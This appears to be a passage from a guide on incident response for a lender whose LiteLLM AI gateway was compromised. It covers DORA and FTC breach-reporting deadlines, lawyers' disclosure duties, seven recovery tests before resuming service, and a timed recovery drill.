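| Initial notification | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
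| Intermediate report | Within 72 hours of the initial notification |
| Final report | Within one month of the intermediate report |

If a bank learns of an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday and classifies it as major at 3 p.m., the initial notification is due by 7 p.m. that day. If the bank needs more than 24 hours to classify the incident as major, the notification is due within four hours of the classification.

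Under the EU's criteria, a successful break-in to a system that supports a critical service can count as a major incident if it may cause data losses. These losses include damage to the accuracy of data, so a bank in the lender's position might have to report the break-in even if nobody copied a file. Firms must also tell clients without undue delay when a major incident affects their financial interests, as overcharging on 840 loans would.

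In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single place to file reports under DORA and several other laws. A bank should confirm the current filing arrangements with its regulator before an incident occurs.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule applies to many financial companies that aren't banks, including mortgage lenders. A company must notify the commission within 30 days of discovering that somebody has acquired unencrypted information about at least 500 customers without permission. Unauthorised access counts as acquisition unless the company has reliable evidence that nobody acquired the information.

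A wrong interest rate alone wouldn't trigger this rule, which concerns the theft of information. But an intruder on the gateway could have read the window's 42,000 loan files in plain text, so the lender would probably have to report the incident. State laws may separately require the lender to notify the borrowers.

The American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which US states largely base their own rules for lawyers, require lawyers to keep clients reasonably informed. Under the association's Formal Opinion 483, from 2018, this includes telling current clients when a data breach has exposed, or is substantially likely to have exposed, important confidential information.

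Model Rule 3.3 also requires lawyers to correct any false statement of important fact or law they have made to a court. If an altered legal API supplied a repealed provision and the lender's lawyer unknowingly cited it in a dispute, the lawyer would have to correct the filing after learning of the mistake, even if that meant revealing the compromise. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge criticised the lawyers for continuing to stand by invented decisions after the court had questioned them.

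NIST warns that notification rules change often. The lender's lawyers should keep a current list of regulators, deadlines and contacts outside the systems an intruder might reach.

### Tests before service resumes

NIST recommends that organisations remove the root cause and check restored systems before using them for live work. For the lender, this could mean passing all of the following tests:

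1. **Every old key fails.** An engineer tries each one with a harmless request and confirms that the provider rejects it. This would have caught the key that LiteLLM's staff marked for revocation in May 2026 but never revoked.
2. **Stored objects and settings match the approved copies.** The comparison covers the complete list of documents, callbacks, users, webhooks and backup routes, so it also reveals additions.
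3. **The software comes from a trusted source.** The October release of LiteLLM carried a genuine signature, and LiteLLM changed its signing key two days later. An operator that still trusts the old key should remove it from its checks.
4. **Control files produce the right answers.** If 2% of replies were still wrong, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be about 0.2%.
5. **Replies match the provider's copies.** The lender compares each of those 300 replies with the version stored at the provider.
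6. **The safeguards work.** The gate rejects a test loan at 6.25%, and creating a test key produces an entry in the audit log.
7. **The lender knows how the intruder got in.** If it doesn't, a named manager has to decide whether to resume and which extra checks to keep.

The seventh test is the easiest to skip when customers are waiting. After the March attack, LiteLLM paused its releases until it had reviewed its suppliers, then resumed with a rebuilt release system. The October attacker got in through a different key, on an experimental tool for running agents. Fixing the cause of one incident is necessary, but it doesn't prevent an attack through a different route.

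The lender should then restart gradually. On the first day, it could run 100 files through the repaired system and have a clerk check each one, which takes a little over three hours at two minutes a file. It can increase the number if the checks keep finding no problems.

Unusual bills in the first weeks after recovery need careful investigation, because they may come from a fault in a new software version. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM stopped some customers' Claude Code requests from reusing stored work. The replies were correct, but the affected teams spent two to three times as much. An operator who had just recovered from a theft could easily have mistaken the extra spending for renewed theft.

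### A drill with a known answer

A drill shows whether the plan works and how long it takes. One engineer makes a harmless change in a test copy of the application, such as replacing the lending policy with a version that adds 2.25 points instead of 2.00. The on-call staff know that a drill will happen that month but not when. They respond as they would to a real attack, but use test keys.

The engineer records the time of each stage:

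| Event | Time | Since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer changes the policy | 9:00 | 0 minutes |
| An alarm goes off | 9:40 | 40 minutes |
| Staff hold all loans | 9:55 | 55 minutes |
| Staff finish replacing the keys | 11:25 | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| Staff finish correcting the files | 14:00 | 5 hours |

Detection took 40 minutes and repair took another 4 hours and 20 minutes. At the lender's normal pace, about 76 files would have gone through before the hold. Faster detection would have reduced that number, but faster key replacement would not, so the lender has more reason to spend money on detection.

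The engineer also knows exactly which files were affected, which nobody knows in a real incident. If the change altered 20 files and staff found 17, their search missed 15% of them. They can then check why it missed the other three, which may have been in a cache or sent to another department.

At least one drill should take place at night, when the usual staff are asleep, and every drill should include sending some files over the separate route. Two drills a year are probably enough for the lender, plus an extra one whenever it replaces its gateway or changes provider.
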